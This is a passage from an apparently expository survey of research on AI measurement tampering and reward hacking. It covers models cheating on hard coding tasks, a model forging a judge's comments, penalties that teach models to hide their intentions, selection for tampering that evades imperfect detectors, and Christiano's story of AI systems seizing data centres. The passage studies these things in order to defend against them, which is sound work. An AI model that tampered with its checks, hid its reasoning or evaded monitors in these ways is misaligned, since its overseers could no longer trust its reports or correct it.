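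Impossible tasks are an extreme case. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) used solvable tasks and varied the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of the cheat separately. The researchers made the word game Wordle harder by reducing the number of guesses from six to two, and made two other puzzles harder in similar ways. Most models cheated more as the games became harder. The researchers then kept the games' difficulty fixed and made the file containing the answer harder to get at, until the model had to find it in a crowded directory and decrypt it. Cheating became rarer at each step. Two models always read the file when the prompt said where it was, and never read it when they had to look for it.

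Both trends match the worked example. The models cheated by looking up answers and exploiting bugs in the games, not by corrupting measurements, and the basic prompt did not prohibit them from reading other files. Still, the results suggest that models respond to how hard each route is. Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a small study of programming agents, also found that attempts to look up the answer were rare on easy problems and more common on hard ones. The agents typically began honestly and started searching when their own work stalled.

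Because of this behavior, the worked example needs correcting, since it assumed that the system tampers in 1% of episodes however difficult the task is. If failure makes a system look for other routes, then on a harder task it earns less reward from honest work and also tries to tamper more often. Suppose that on the task with a 0.01% success rate the system tampers in 10% of episodes. Over 100,000 episodes, it then earns 270 rewards from tampering and 9 from honest work.

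In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between failure and cheating inside the models. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in them, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story. They then measured how strongly this "task badness" signal was present while the model worked on contradictory programming tasks. In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose over the ten turns before the model cheated and fell afterwards.

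The researchers also changed the signal directly. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the signal reduced the rate to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but spent longer trying honest repairs. On another task, adding to the signal raised the rate from 41% to 87%. This is evidence that the state associated with failure helps cause the cheating, at least in Qwen. But no particular level of the signal made cheating inevitable, and in GPT-OSS-20B the signal did not distinguish runs that ended in cheating from runs that failed honestly. In preliminary runs, Gemma-4-31B honestly solved programming problems that were within its ability, even though it had access to a forbidden function that returned the answers.

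These studies tested finished models, so none of them shows how training selects between honest work and tampering. The models had already been through reinforcement learning, and Gui argues that they learned their shortcuts then, in environments that leaked the answers. If so, their behavior on hard tasks is partly a result of what that training selected for.

Impossible tasks may also be uncommon in training. *SpecGuard* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting such conflicts before an agent starts work, collected 22 that had arisen naturally in recent software projects. This shows that they occur, but not how often. Developers also have a reason to remove tasks that a system always fails because, as Gui explains, such tasks teach little, and the most useful ones are those that the system sometimes solves. This favors the skeptics, since it keeps most training in the range where honest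 work regularly earns rewards. But if a system always fails a task honestly and occasionally passes by tampering, the task's rewards look like those of a difficult but solvable task, so developers who judge tasks only by their rewards would keep it.

### Is honesty the simpler solution?

A related argument for expecting honest systems relies on inductive bias. An honest system needs only one account of the world, whereas a deceptive one must track both what is true and what it wants people to believe. If training tends to find simpler solutions first, it may settle on honesty even when deception would score slightly better. The same reasoning applies to tampering, because a system that fakes the readings needs to understand both the sensors and the diamond.

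Christiano, Cotra and Xu's report, which introduced the diamond example, gives a reason to doubt that honesty is simpler. They imagine adding a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases where they know the answer. The reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after looking at the camera images.

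The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers whenever people can tell what happened. They differ if, for example, someone has stolen the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. A direct translator has to match people's concepts with the predictor's, which may be very different. A human simulator needs a model of how people interpret pictures, which does not have to become more complicated as the predictor does. Honesty could therefore be the more complicated solution, particularly in a system that understands the world in ways people do not. The simulator also fits the training data better where people have mislabeled cases.

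Ajeya Cotra returns to the simplicity argument in Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a supplement to her essay on how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. She compares an honest system with one that plays the training game, her term for trying to look good to overseers while disregarding their intent when that earns more reward. She accepts that simplicity might decide the outcome if the honest system earned almost as much reward. But she expects it to earn significantly less, because people have large blind spots and biases when they give rewards. She adds that people also find lying difficult but often do it when the stakes are high, as undercover agents do. She attributes this difficulty to their particular evolutionary history, which an AI system does not share, although training for honesty might produce something similar.

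Her answer depends on the dishonest system collecting the extra reward. This is plausible when a person rates an essay and the system only has to flatter that person's opinions. It is less plausible with three well-separated sensors, where most forgeries fail. In that case an honest system may earn more reward than one that tampers, so simplicity does not have to overcome a reward advantage for tampering.

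Some researchers are optimistic about inductive bias because gradient descent has often worked better than theory suggested. Very large networks, for instance, often do well on new data when they might have been expected to just memorize their training data. Cotra replies in Cold Takes that these successes show that gradient descent finds solutions that score well on both old and new data, but not that it finds the solution people intended when a different one would score higher.

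Cotra also describes evidence that would give her more confidence in arguments from inductive bias. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing the color red, and then set up training that rewards using it. They would predict that the model will instead learn something more natural for gradient descent, such as approaching purple objects, and such predictions would come true many times in different areas. The six models that learned arithmetic instead of cheating in *Countdown-Code* are not quite an example, because nobody had predicted the result from a known bias, and those models may not have tried altering the files often enough for the reward to have an effect.

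Cotra concedes much of the difficulty objection for outright break-ins, in which a system might edit the record of its actions before people review it or alter the software they use to enter scores. She considers this more speculative than exploiting people's biases. Depending on a company's security, opportunities for break-ins may be rare, and the system may consistently find it easier to earn reward in more ordinary ways. But she expects those ordinary ways to include a lot of manipulation, so even if sensors and servers are too hard to corrupt, the system may still learn to mislead the people who rate its work.

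## Would early, crude tampering be caught and trained away?

The third objection is that even if tampering is possible and systems in training sometimes try it, the first ones to try will do it badly. A weak system will overlook a sensor or leave a log that doesn't match the camera footage. Its developers will then notice, penalize the behavior and repair the sensor it tampered with, while the system is still too weak to do much harm.

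### Traces of failed tampering

Roger and colleagues give the main reason to expect failed tampering to leave traces. When an honest attempt to protect a diamond fails, the diamond is gone and every sensor shows it. Failed tampering can instead produce readings that contradict each other. If a system hacks only one of two cameras, one shows a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If it hacks both badly, the footage may look fake.

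With the three sensors from the previous section, early tampering could leave plenty of evidence. A system with an independent 30% chance of fooling each sensor fools all three in 2.7% of its attempts and none in 34.3%. In the other 63% it fools one or two, and the readings conflict. The owner would see about 23 sets of conflicting readings for every successful forgery. Even if the system improved to a 90% chance of fooling each sensor, the readings would still conflict in 27% of its attempts.

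This depends on the sensors being separate, because a failed break-in to a shared log may leave all the readings untouched. Roger and colleagues accept that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. They also point out that someone other than the system may be tampering. If a thief attacks the sensors while the system defends them, a detector that looks for signs of interference could count against a system that did its job.

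Once developers know how a system cheats, they can often stop it. The training environment in *Shallow Beliefs* contained 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by hardcoding the expected outputs. The researchers also built a version without these loopholes and trained models on it. But they knew what to fix because they had designed the loopholes themselves.

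Detection is also easier when the loophole is known. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a response as cheating if it earns reward with the loophole in place but not once the loophole is removed. When the loophole is a hint that gives away the answer, researchers substitute a wrong hint and see whether the model now fails. The test is precise, but developers can use it only for loopholes that someone has already found.

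### Redwood Research's detection benchmark

Developers need a more general detector to catch unfamiliar kinds of tampering. Roger and colleagues built their 2023 benchmark to test whether a model's internal activity could provide one. Each of its four datasets contains trusted examples, which are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, and untrusted examples, in which the measurements are sometimes wrong. The detector gets no information about which measurements are wrong.

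The benchmark scores a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. In a fake positive, only the measurements are good. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Dataset | Outcome to detect | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is still there after the code runs | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
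| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A passage meets a given condition | Three features of a rewritten version of the passage | Two methods beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | The results of its tests | No method beat the baselines |

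GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote the stories and judged what the auditor would find. In one story, an AI with two months to make $5 billion plans to forge the bank's website and trick the auditor into using the forgery. In other stories, the AI earns real money through hacking or identity theft, which makes detection harder because these methods sound like tampering but aren't.

Every method starts with a language model trained to predict the measurements. The researchers hoped predicting the sensor readings would require the model to work out whether the diamond is there. Most methods then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

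One detection technique, "probing for evidence of tampering", closely matches the skeptics' argument. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements. If the probe learns what failed tampering looks like inside the model, it may also recognize successful tampering, where the measurements agree. Crude tampering would then give developers the examples they need to catch subtle tampering.

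The other methods use different clues:

- **Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger to it than real ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure** first removes the information about whether all the measurements are good, then trains a probe on the trusted examples.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning** changes the training of the model itself. When the model learns to predict whether all measurements are good, it does not see the untrusted examples where at least one is bad.

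Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the stories and beat the baselines on the text properties, but did worse than the baselines on function correctness. The paper contradicts itself about the diamonds. According to its main text, no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but its summary table shows four that did.

Failed tampering leaves strong traces only in the diamond and story datasets, and Roger and colleagues found their results on those two the most encouraging. They could not tell whether their simple methods failed on the other datasets because the methods were weak or because the datasets were unrealistic. They also expected the methods to fail badly in some important cases.

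The researchers wrote the tampering into the data, so nothing in the benchmark was trying to evade detection. In real training, a system has an incentive to avoid contradictory measurements, so there might be too few examples to train the probe. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering. Developers could also train a version of the system with weaker penalties for contradictions, in an environment where tampering does less harm, and collect its failures.

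Their plan lets developers tolerate some tampering at first, as long as the detectors learn from it and eventually drive it to zero. The plan suits concrete, short-term outcomes, such as whether an AI-run power plant is really generating electricity or the AI has hacked the meters. One researcher who had used the benchmark later doubted that anyone could build such reliable, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. The researcher was also disappointed that few others had taken it up.

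Later work on a related problem had mixed results. EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:", then tried to detect the Bob-like behavior without labeled examples of it. *MAD research update* cites an average AUROC of 0.95 from this work. But *MAD research update 2* reports much worse detection on non-arithmetic tasks when the underlying model was Llama 3.1 8B instead of Mistral 7B. Llama's internal activity differed less between the two kinds of prompt. A detector that works on one model may therefore fail on another of similar size given the same training.

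ARC hopes for a method that would work for any model. Real readings are consistent because a diamond is present, while faked readings are consistent because someone designed them to look that way. If a program could always detect such a difference in a model's internal workings, subtle tampering would be as visible as crude tampering. In its post, ARC estimated a chance of about 20% that a formal version of this idea is true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

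The prime-number test from the previous section illustrates one reason for doubt. The number 561 passes the Fermat test without being prime, but a stronger test, Rabin–Miller, can expose it. If n is prime, the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 is not prime. A good detector exists, but ARC sees no obvious way to derive it automatically from the Fermat test, and mathematicians did not have such tests until the 1970s. Similarly, there might be a good tampering detector that training can't find.

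### Selection with an imperfect detector

If a detector catches crude tampering more often than subtle tampering, penalties can eliminate the crude kind while the subtle kind spreads. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, and tampering earns 1 if overseers miss it and −1 if they catch it. If they catch a share d of all attempts, tampering earns on average:

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

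Suppose overseers catch half of the crude attempts and 5% of the subtle ones. Crude tampering then earns an average reward of 0, and subtle tampering earns 0.9. At the start, the system works honestly in 90% of episodes, tampers crudely in 9% and tampers subtly in 1%. Each update multiplies each behavior's share by e to the power of its average reward, then rescales the shares to total 100%. Before rescaling, one update multiplies the share of honest work by 1.82, crude tampering by 1 and subtle tampering by 2.46.

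| Updates | Honest work | Crude tampering | Subtle tampering | Episodes where overseers catch tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 94.8% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 0.02% | 18.2% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 50% | 0.0006% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 18.2% | almost 0 | 81.8% | 4.1% |

Subtle tampering nearly quintuples over the first five updates, and after about 15 it is as common as honest work. The skeptics appear to be right during those first five updates because honest work also becomes more common, and the amount of tampering that overseers catch falls to about a tenth of what it was.

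The number 15 depends on the assumed size of each update. This rule also lets rare behaviors grow faster than the formula in the first section does. Under that formula, the initial push toward honest work would be about 13 times as large as the push toward subtle tampering, so subtle tampering would take much longer to catch up. It would still overtake honest work eventually, because it earns more reward.

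Skeptics can reply that the overseers in the example are not very good. If they caught more than 20% of subtle attempts, subtle tampering would earn less than the 0.6 that honest work earns, and it would fade too. If they caught 25%, its share would fall from 1% to about 0.25% in 15 updates. The threshold depends on how well the system does the real task. If honest work earns h on average, overseers must catch more than (1 − h)/2 of the attempts. The threshold is 5% when honest work earns 0.9, and 40% when it earns 0.2.

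A harsher penalty would lower the threshold. If caught tampering earned −9 instead of −1, a 5% detection rate would reduce the average reward for subtle tampering to 0.5, and honest work would earn more. But overseers also make false accusations. If they wrongly gave the same penalty to just over 1% of honest episodes, the average reward for honest work would fall below 0.5, and tampering would again earn more. Overseers can therefore rely on harsh penalties only if their detector has a low false positive rate.

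Subtle tampering also can't spread if the system never tries it. Skeptics can add that a system may learn subtle tampering through crude tampering, so removing the crude kind early would keep the skill from developing. But a system might also learn what it needs from ordinary work on software and security, and a low starting rate provides limited protection. If the system tampered subtly in one episode out of 10,000, subtle tampering would catch up with honest work after about 30 updates instead of 15.

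The last column of the table supports the skeptics. After the initial fall, the number of cases overseers catch rises, because even a 5% detection rate produces many cases once subtle tampering is common. If overseers investigate the increase and improve their detector, they can still reverse the trend. The danger is greater if they take the early fall as proof of success and stop looking, or if the next improvement leaves an even subtler method undetected.

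### Changing the training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra argues that a capable system would adapt to such corrections. She imagines a company that is racing to build powerful models and takes only simple safety measures. It trains a model called Alex on human feedback across a wide range of tasks. Alex understands that it is in training and knows a lot about the people who rate it. Cotra wants to show what would happen if companies behaved this way, and does not predict that they will.

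One of those measures is "training out" bad behavior. When the company discovers that Alex earned reward by doing something bad, it changes the reward to a large negative value. Cotra expects this and similar measures to work well on everyday problems, such as Alex making prejudiced remarks or deleting an entire codebase. They might work well enough for the company to consider Alex safe to release.

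But she argues that Alex would adapt to them and keep playing the training game. If the company hires more thoughtful raters, it will reward Alex for finding out what those raters miss. If it sets traps in which lying appears to earn more reward, it will reward Alex for recognizing traps. If it penalizes Alex for trying to seize control, Alex may become more patient, and its developers will then get fewer warnings.

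Cotra concludes that honesty can at best earn the same reward as playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation where Alex could realize that dishonesty would earn more. If there are even a few such situations, the best strategy is to behave well and watch for them.

How strongly training favors this strategy depends on how often the opportunities arise. In the example above, suppose one system always works honestly, while another works honestly in 99% of episodes and tampers subtly in 1%. The first earns an average of 0.600 and the second 0.603. If the second strategy starts with a 1% share, it needs about 1,500 updates to reach an equal share. With an advantage this small, inductive bias or chance could decide the outcome. Cotra's argument is stronger where raters often make mistakes that a system can exploit than where a system could gain only from an occasional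 break-in.

The argument also depends on the system thinking about its overseers, because a mere habit of rewriting tests would weaken under penalties rather than adapt to them.

### Hardening sensors until a sudden failure

ARC makes a related argument that doesn't require a system to know it is in training. Suppose the vault system covers the camera, and the owner responds by adding a scale. A later system puts a weight on the scale, and the owner adds a detector for reflected light. After each repair, keeping the diamond safe is again the easiest way to get good readings, so the vault works as intended, perhaps for years. But each repair only makes tampering harder. The systems still select actions by the readings, and a later one may be capable enough to defeat every sensor at once.

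The transition from tampering that is usually caught to tampering that usually succeeds could be abrupt. With ten independent sensors, a system that fools each one 90% of the time fools all ten in 35% of attempts. If it fools each one 99% of the time, it fools all ten in 90% of attempts.

Skeptics can reply that with a 90% chance of fooling each sensor, about 65% of attempts would fool some sensors but not all, which would give the owner plenty of warning. This assumes that the system makes attempts that are likely to fail, as a policy that acts partly at random might. But the SmartVault compares predicted readings before it acts, so if its predictions are accurate, it will not choose a plan that leaves the scale contradicting the camera. It may keep guarding the diamond until it finds a plan it expects to fool every sensor. A sudden failure is therefore much more plausible for a system that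 predicts its chances well than for one that learns by trial and error.

ARC also explains how developers might stay ahead of a powerful AI. Other AI systems could help them design sensors and find weaknesses. Many of the most worrying plans involve creating another agent to do the tampering, and developers could watch for that. ARC grants that such measures might work for a long time, possibly even on systems well beyond human ability.

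### Why would no attempt slip through?

Online discussion of an essay on AI risk by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman turned to whether developers would notice tampering in time. One participant imagined an AI that writes software for a business. The business could judge the code by reading it, or run it and check resource usage and user reports during the first hour. Running it is a much better test, so competition pushes businesses to do that. But this also selects for software that hides evidence of trouble, alters logs or fakes user reports.

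The participant thought small incidents of this kind were likely and did not matter much. Their wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same methods. They saw some good in that, since it would give researchers a concrete problem to work on.

They worried about one way of correcting short-term tampering. The business might discover some tampering weeks later, for instance by talking to users directly, label those incidents as bad and add them to the training data. The AI could then learn not to tamper, or it could learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover. In the second case, the training would have given the AI a reason to care about the longer term.

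Even without training on the discovered incidents, a business could end up selecting for systems that wait to tamper. Suppose 95% of systems care only about the next hour and 5% have longer-term aims. The 95% take every chance to fake the first hour's measurements and get caught later. When the business discards them, it is left with the 5%, which had a reason to wait.

Another participant objected that this requires businesses to ignore a problem they keep running into. Hiding tampering almost perfectly sounds difficult even for a superhuman AI, so some of the damage should become visible and alarm people. A business that employs a misaligned AI also suffers much of the harm itself, as it would with a dishonest employee, so it has a reason to act.

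Someone else replied that people might see the failures and still draw the wrong conclusion. If training reduces accounting fraud by AI systems, businesses may treat the remaining cases as ordinary flaws in an improving method. Humans also commit fraud all the time, and a famous case doesn't make everyone stop trusting the people they know. Each business also has an immediate reason to stop the visible fraud, but much less reason to find out why it happened.

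The participant who had raised the problem partly agreed with the objection. They did not expect AI to be very good at tampering until training made it so, and they expected risky tampering to have some effect on profits. But businesses can quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt profits, and that training could itself leave hidden tampering behind. They accepted that someone could reasonably put the chance of avoiding serious trouble at 75%, but thought 99% would be hard to defend.

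So the worry can hold even if developers catch some attempts. Many can still slip through, as they do in the table, if developers penalize only the cases they find. The participants disagreed mainly about how developers would react to early failures, which the selection example cannot settle.

One of the essay's authors expected businesses to give separate AI systems separate jobs, each with a concrete, measurable goal. For example, a system that tests software would be rewarded for finding bugs in the code that another system writes. The first participant agreed, but thought the testing system might also exaggerate the importance of its findings if it could get away with it. Human managers would then have to judge between two AI experts whose work they might not understand.

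### What corrections have done in experiments

Two of the experiments described earlier support the skeptics. Corrections helped in *Shallow Beliefs*, where the researchers removed the loopholes, and in Metoyer's grid world, where each press of the reset button carried a penalty. In both cases, the researchers knew exactly which behavior they wanted to prevent. Denison and colleagues tried retraining that did not target reward editing directly, and it did not eliminate the editing.

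*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 post, describes an experiment in which the researchers removed all the cheating they could find in the training data. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with one incorrect test. The prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to add a special case for the incorrect one, and it added one in 28% of its responses. The researchers kept only the solutions that an AI judge classed as honest. They checked many of these by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed.

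They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions, using prompts without the instruction that encouraged cheating. After this training, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in, the training made cheating less common, as expected.

The training probably also reinforced the reasoning that came before each answer. Half of that reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% recognized that one was wrong. The model seems to have learned to think about passing the tests even when nobody had asked it to. The same data also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, but still more than if the instruction had stayed in the prompt.

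This result weakens the assumption that accurate detection is enough, because a perfect detector of cheating in the final answers would have approved all of the training data. But the experiment covered specification gaming on only one type of programming task, and the model learned by imitating selected solutions, not from rewards. The researchers think this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat. A commenter expected that much longer training on honest solutions would eventually reduce the cheating.

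Overseers could penalize the suspicious reasoning too. But OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that strong penalties for visible bad reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. This is the clearest experimental parallel to the table, since the penalty removed the misbehavior overseers could see and left misbehavior that was harder to detect.

Outside controlled experiments, developers have noticed serious misbehavior late. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked on deceiving the scorer for days, and Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal how badly some of its models would behave. These cases count against the expectation that developers will catch tampering while it is still minor, though they do not show that penalties made the behavior subtler.

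One could test this directly by penalizing the tampering that overseers catch during training and checking the results with a measurement that never affects the reward, such as a hidden scale in the vault. If the camera gave good readings more often while the scale also showed an empty pedestal more often, the penalties would be selecting for subtle tampering. The test would be less reliable for a system capable enough to guess that the scale was there.

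## Does oversight weaken as systems outgrow their overseers?

Someone who accepts that overseers catch most tampering today may still expect them to catch less of it later. One reason, capability asymmetry, is that a system may be able to corrupt a measurement in ways its overseers don't know about, so their checks miss it. Another, degrading oversight, is that checks may become rarer, slower or more dependent on other AI systems as AI systems do more work at greater speed.

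In the previous section's main example, overseers had to catch more than 20% of tampering attempts to stop tampering from spreading. Suppose they inspect half of all episodes, and each inspection exposes tampering half the time. They then catch 25% of attempts, and tampering fades. If the system finds a method that only 30% of inspections expose, they catch 15%, and tampering spreads. They also catch 15% if inspections still expose tampering half the time but the overseers can inspect only 30% of episodes.

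Either change can happen without the other. A system far more capable than its overseers could fool them even if they spent a month on every inspection. Overseers could also miss crude tampering by a system no cleverer than they are if it wrote a thousand reports a day and they read only ten.

Progress in capability also supports the skeptics' case, because as a system gets more reward from honest work, overseers can deter tampering with a lower detection rate. A rate of 15% may then be enough. Both replies therefore apply mainly to work that a system can't yet do reliably by honest means.

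### Christiano's failure story

In 2021, Paul Christiano published a story in which oversight fails for both reasons. AI systems begin to run factories, shipping, construction and investment. At first people understand what the systems are doing, but as the economy speeds up, they can no longer tell why one factory design is better than another. They judge by results instead, checking whether companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, and simulated wars leave their cities safe.

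Some systems then tamper crudely. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In a war game, defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything there look fine.

People discover these failures and repair the measurements, much as the skeptics predict. They penalize fraud discovered later, correct the audited figures, audit the auditors, check on the city by satellite, and install a hundred cameras where there used to be one. The systems learn to use early readings to predict what people will conclude next year. After the repairs, things have to look good for longer, but the systems still aim to make them look good.

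Meanwhile, people understand less and less. Factories mostly make parts for other factories, and company heads depend on AI assistants to tell them what their companies are doing. When drones create a risk of theft and kidnapping, new regulations make attacks traceable and cities stay fairly safe. Nobody really understands how the regulations work, and other AI systems maintain the records behind them.

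People could still shut everything down, but life is improving, and a country that shut down alone would fall behind its rivals militarily. For a while, AI watchdogs explain real dangers and people act on the warnings. Later, people can't distinguish real warnings from invented ones. Some auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report one that they can't demonstrate in terms people would understand.

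The systems prevent any disaster that would show up on camera. Eventually they insert flaws into the sensors, seize the data centers, and replace the records with ones that always show good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and humans end up dead or powerless without any report mentioning it.

Each system in the story looks for actions that people will judge to be good in hindsight. Its goal doesn't have to be reward, just as the vault system's goal was a picture of a diamond, so Turner's argument does not rule the story out.

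### How likely did Christiano think it was?

In Christiano's story, aligning AI is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and things turn out worse than in his main forecast. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of these, but those percentiles are not a probability for the whole story. He also thought it somewhat unlikely that the systems' motives would follow so naturally from their training objectives. If they had other motives, he expected failure to come somewhat earlier and look different.

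One commenter asked why a security system would not earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano agreed that if people could follow such an explanation, they would train systems to give it. The story therefore requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after another AI has pointed out every problem with it. The plan might depend on interactions between computer systems that people can't work out, or on effects that would be too expensive to test. He said this was one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his usual view.

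Another commenter asked why researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment. Christiano replied that they do, and that it was not clear this would change the outcome. But he thought that in reality AI systems would more likely have enough time to help solve the problem before events became incomprehensible. He guessed that the transition from a slightly strange world to runaway technological change would take 3 to 30 years, and the story is set in a 3-year version.

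In the story, many competing AI systems also end up on the same side. Christiano thought that if many of them would do well in a world where people are deluded, they might all push toward it, with or without an explicit agreement.

Some readers doubted that people would lose their understanding of individual machines. One argued that someone understands each layer of today's complicated technology, and that reports would still show how well a design performs for its cost. Another thought that an AI designing cars could hardly hide a weapon in the steering wheel, especially if independent suppliers made the parts. According to another reply, the AI would more likely leave out structure that the collision tests did not require. People would then die in kinds of crash the tests did not cover, and the designers could add a new test within a week.

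This argument works well for cars because crashes are frequent and society survives them. Christiano answered that reports about outcomes are the kind of understanding that worries him. They provide little information about a failure that has never happened, and pressure to reduce near misses may just turn those near misses into catastrophes.

### Is checking easier than doing?

Skeptics can reply that overseers do not have to be as capable as the systems they oversee, because checking is often easier than doing. Finding the two prime factors of a huge number may take years of computation, but anyone with a computer can multiply the factors to check them. Similarly, an owner who could never outwit a thief can open the vault and see whether the diamond is there.

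This works when a short, independent test settles the question, as when one failed test proves that a program is wrong. It works less well when the test relies on records the system can influence, or when the overseer has to rule out every hidden flaw. A program can pass a thousand tests and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone can trigger later.

Checking a system's work may also get harder as the system improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, but also become better critics. How well overseers can keep up therefore depends partly on whether they can use such critics.

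### Can other AI systems help?

In the discussion of his story, Christiano argued that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. If an attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to mislead, an equally capable defender can predict its effect too. An overseer with an honest assistant as capable as the attacker would then be at much less of a disadvantage. A commenter doubted that this would work for philosophical arguments, where nobody has a reliable method for finding mistakes. In practice, developers who do not yet know whether their most capable system is honest may also have to rely on a weaker one as the assistant.

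"Scalable oversight" refers to methods of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while working on difficult tasks. These participants did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people working without it.

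In debate, a more structured method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

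Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which might be arguing for the false statement, did not help. Since guessing would be right half the time, people who judged alone after a debate were still a weak check. With weighted votes from several people, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. If developers replace human judges with AI because people are too slow, they can't assume debate will help the AI judges as much as it helps people.

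Elasky and colleagues studied when assistance improves oversight. An AI judge had to decide whether a stronger model's answer to a programming or logic problem was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding an AI critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers, and accepting wrong answers during training would reinforce bad work.

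The critic helped only when it could classify answers more accurately than the judge could and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to verify. In the other two pairings, judges did far less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and their verdicts did not improve. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues regard these two conditions as a hypothesis. Still, the result suggests that adding another AI can reduce the amount of checking.

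### Training against a weaker judge

These studies tested finished models, while *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) examined what training selects for when a weaker AI judge supplies the reward. The Google DeepMind team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the share of favorable votes was the reward. The researchers also compared the answers with the known solutions but kept this comparison out of the reward, so it served the same purpose as the hidden scale in the vault.

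When the judge worked alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost 100% of the time at 60%. Forging the judge's comments is close to measurement tampering, because it interferes with the process that produces the verdict. Most people would probably notice the forgery, so how easy tampering is to detect can depend on the overseer.

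The judge's checks also became more superficial, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The researchers had not changed the judge, so the cause must have been the answers it was reading. Oversight can therefore weaken even if nobody decides to spend less on it.

The researchers then trained the same model to act as a critic, and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that peak. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. When the researchers weakened the judge, the model learned to fool it sooner, but letting the model respond to the critic in an extra round partly made up for this.

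However, the critic can also win by fooling the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing very long critiques. The main experiments therefore limited critiques to at most 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining complicated errors. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations, which the judge often accepted as real. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead models to fool the judge unless developers impose such limits.

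The experiment is good evidence that training against a weaker overseer can select for deceiving it, and that AI help can prevent much of this. But the experiment used mathematics problems, which have definite answers. In fields without definite answers, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary, and rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

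p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

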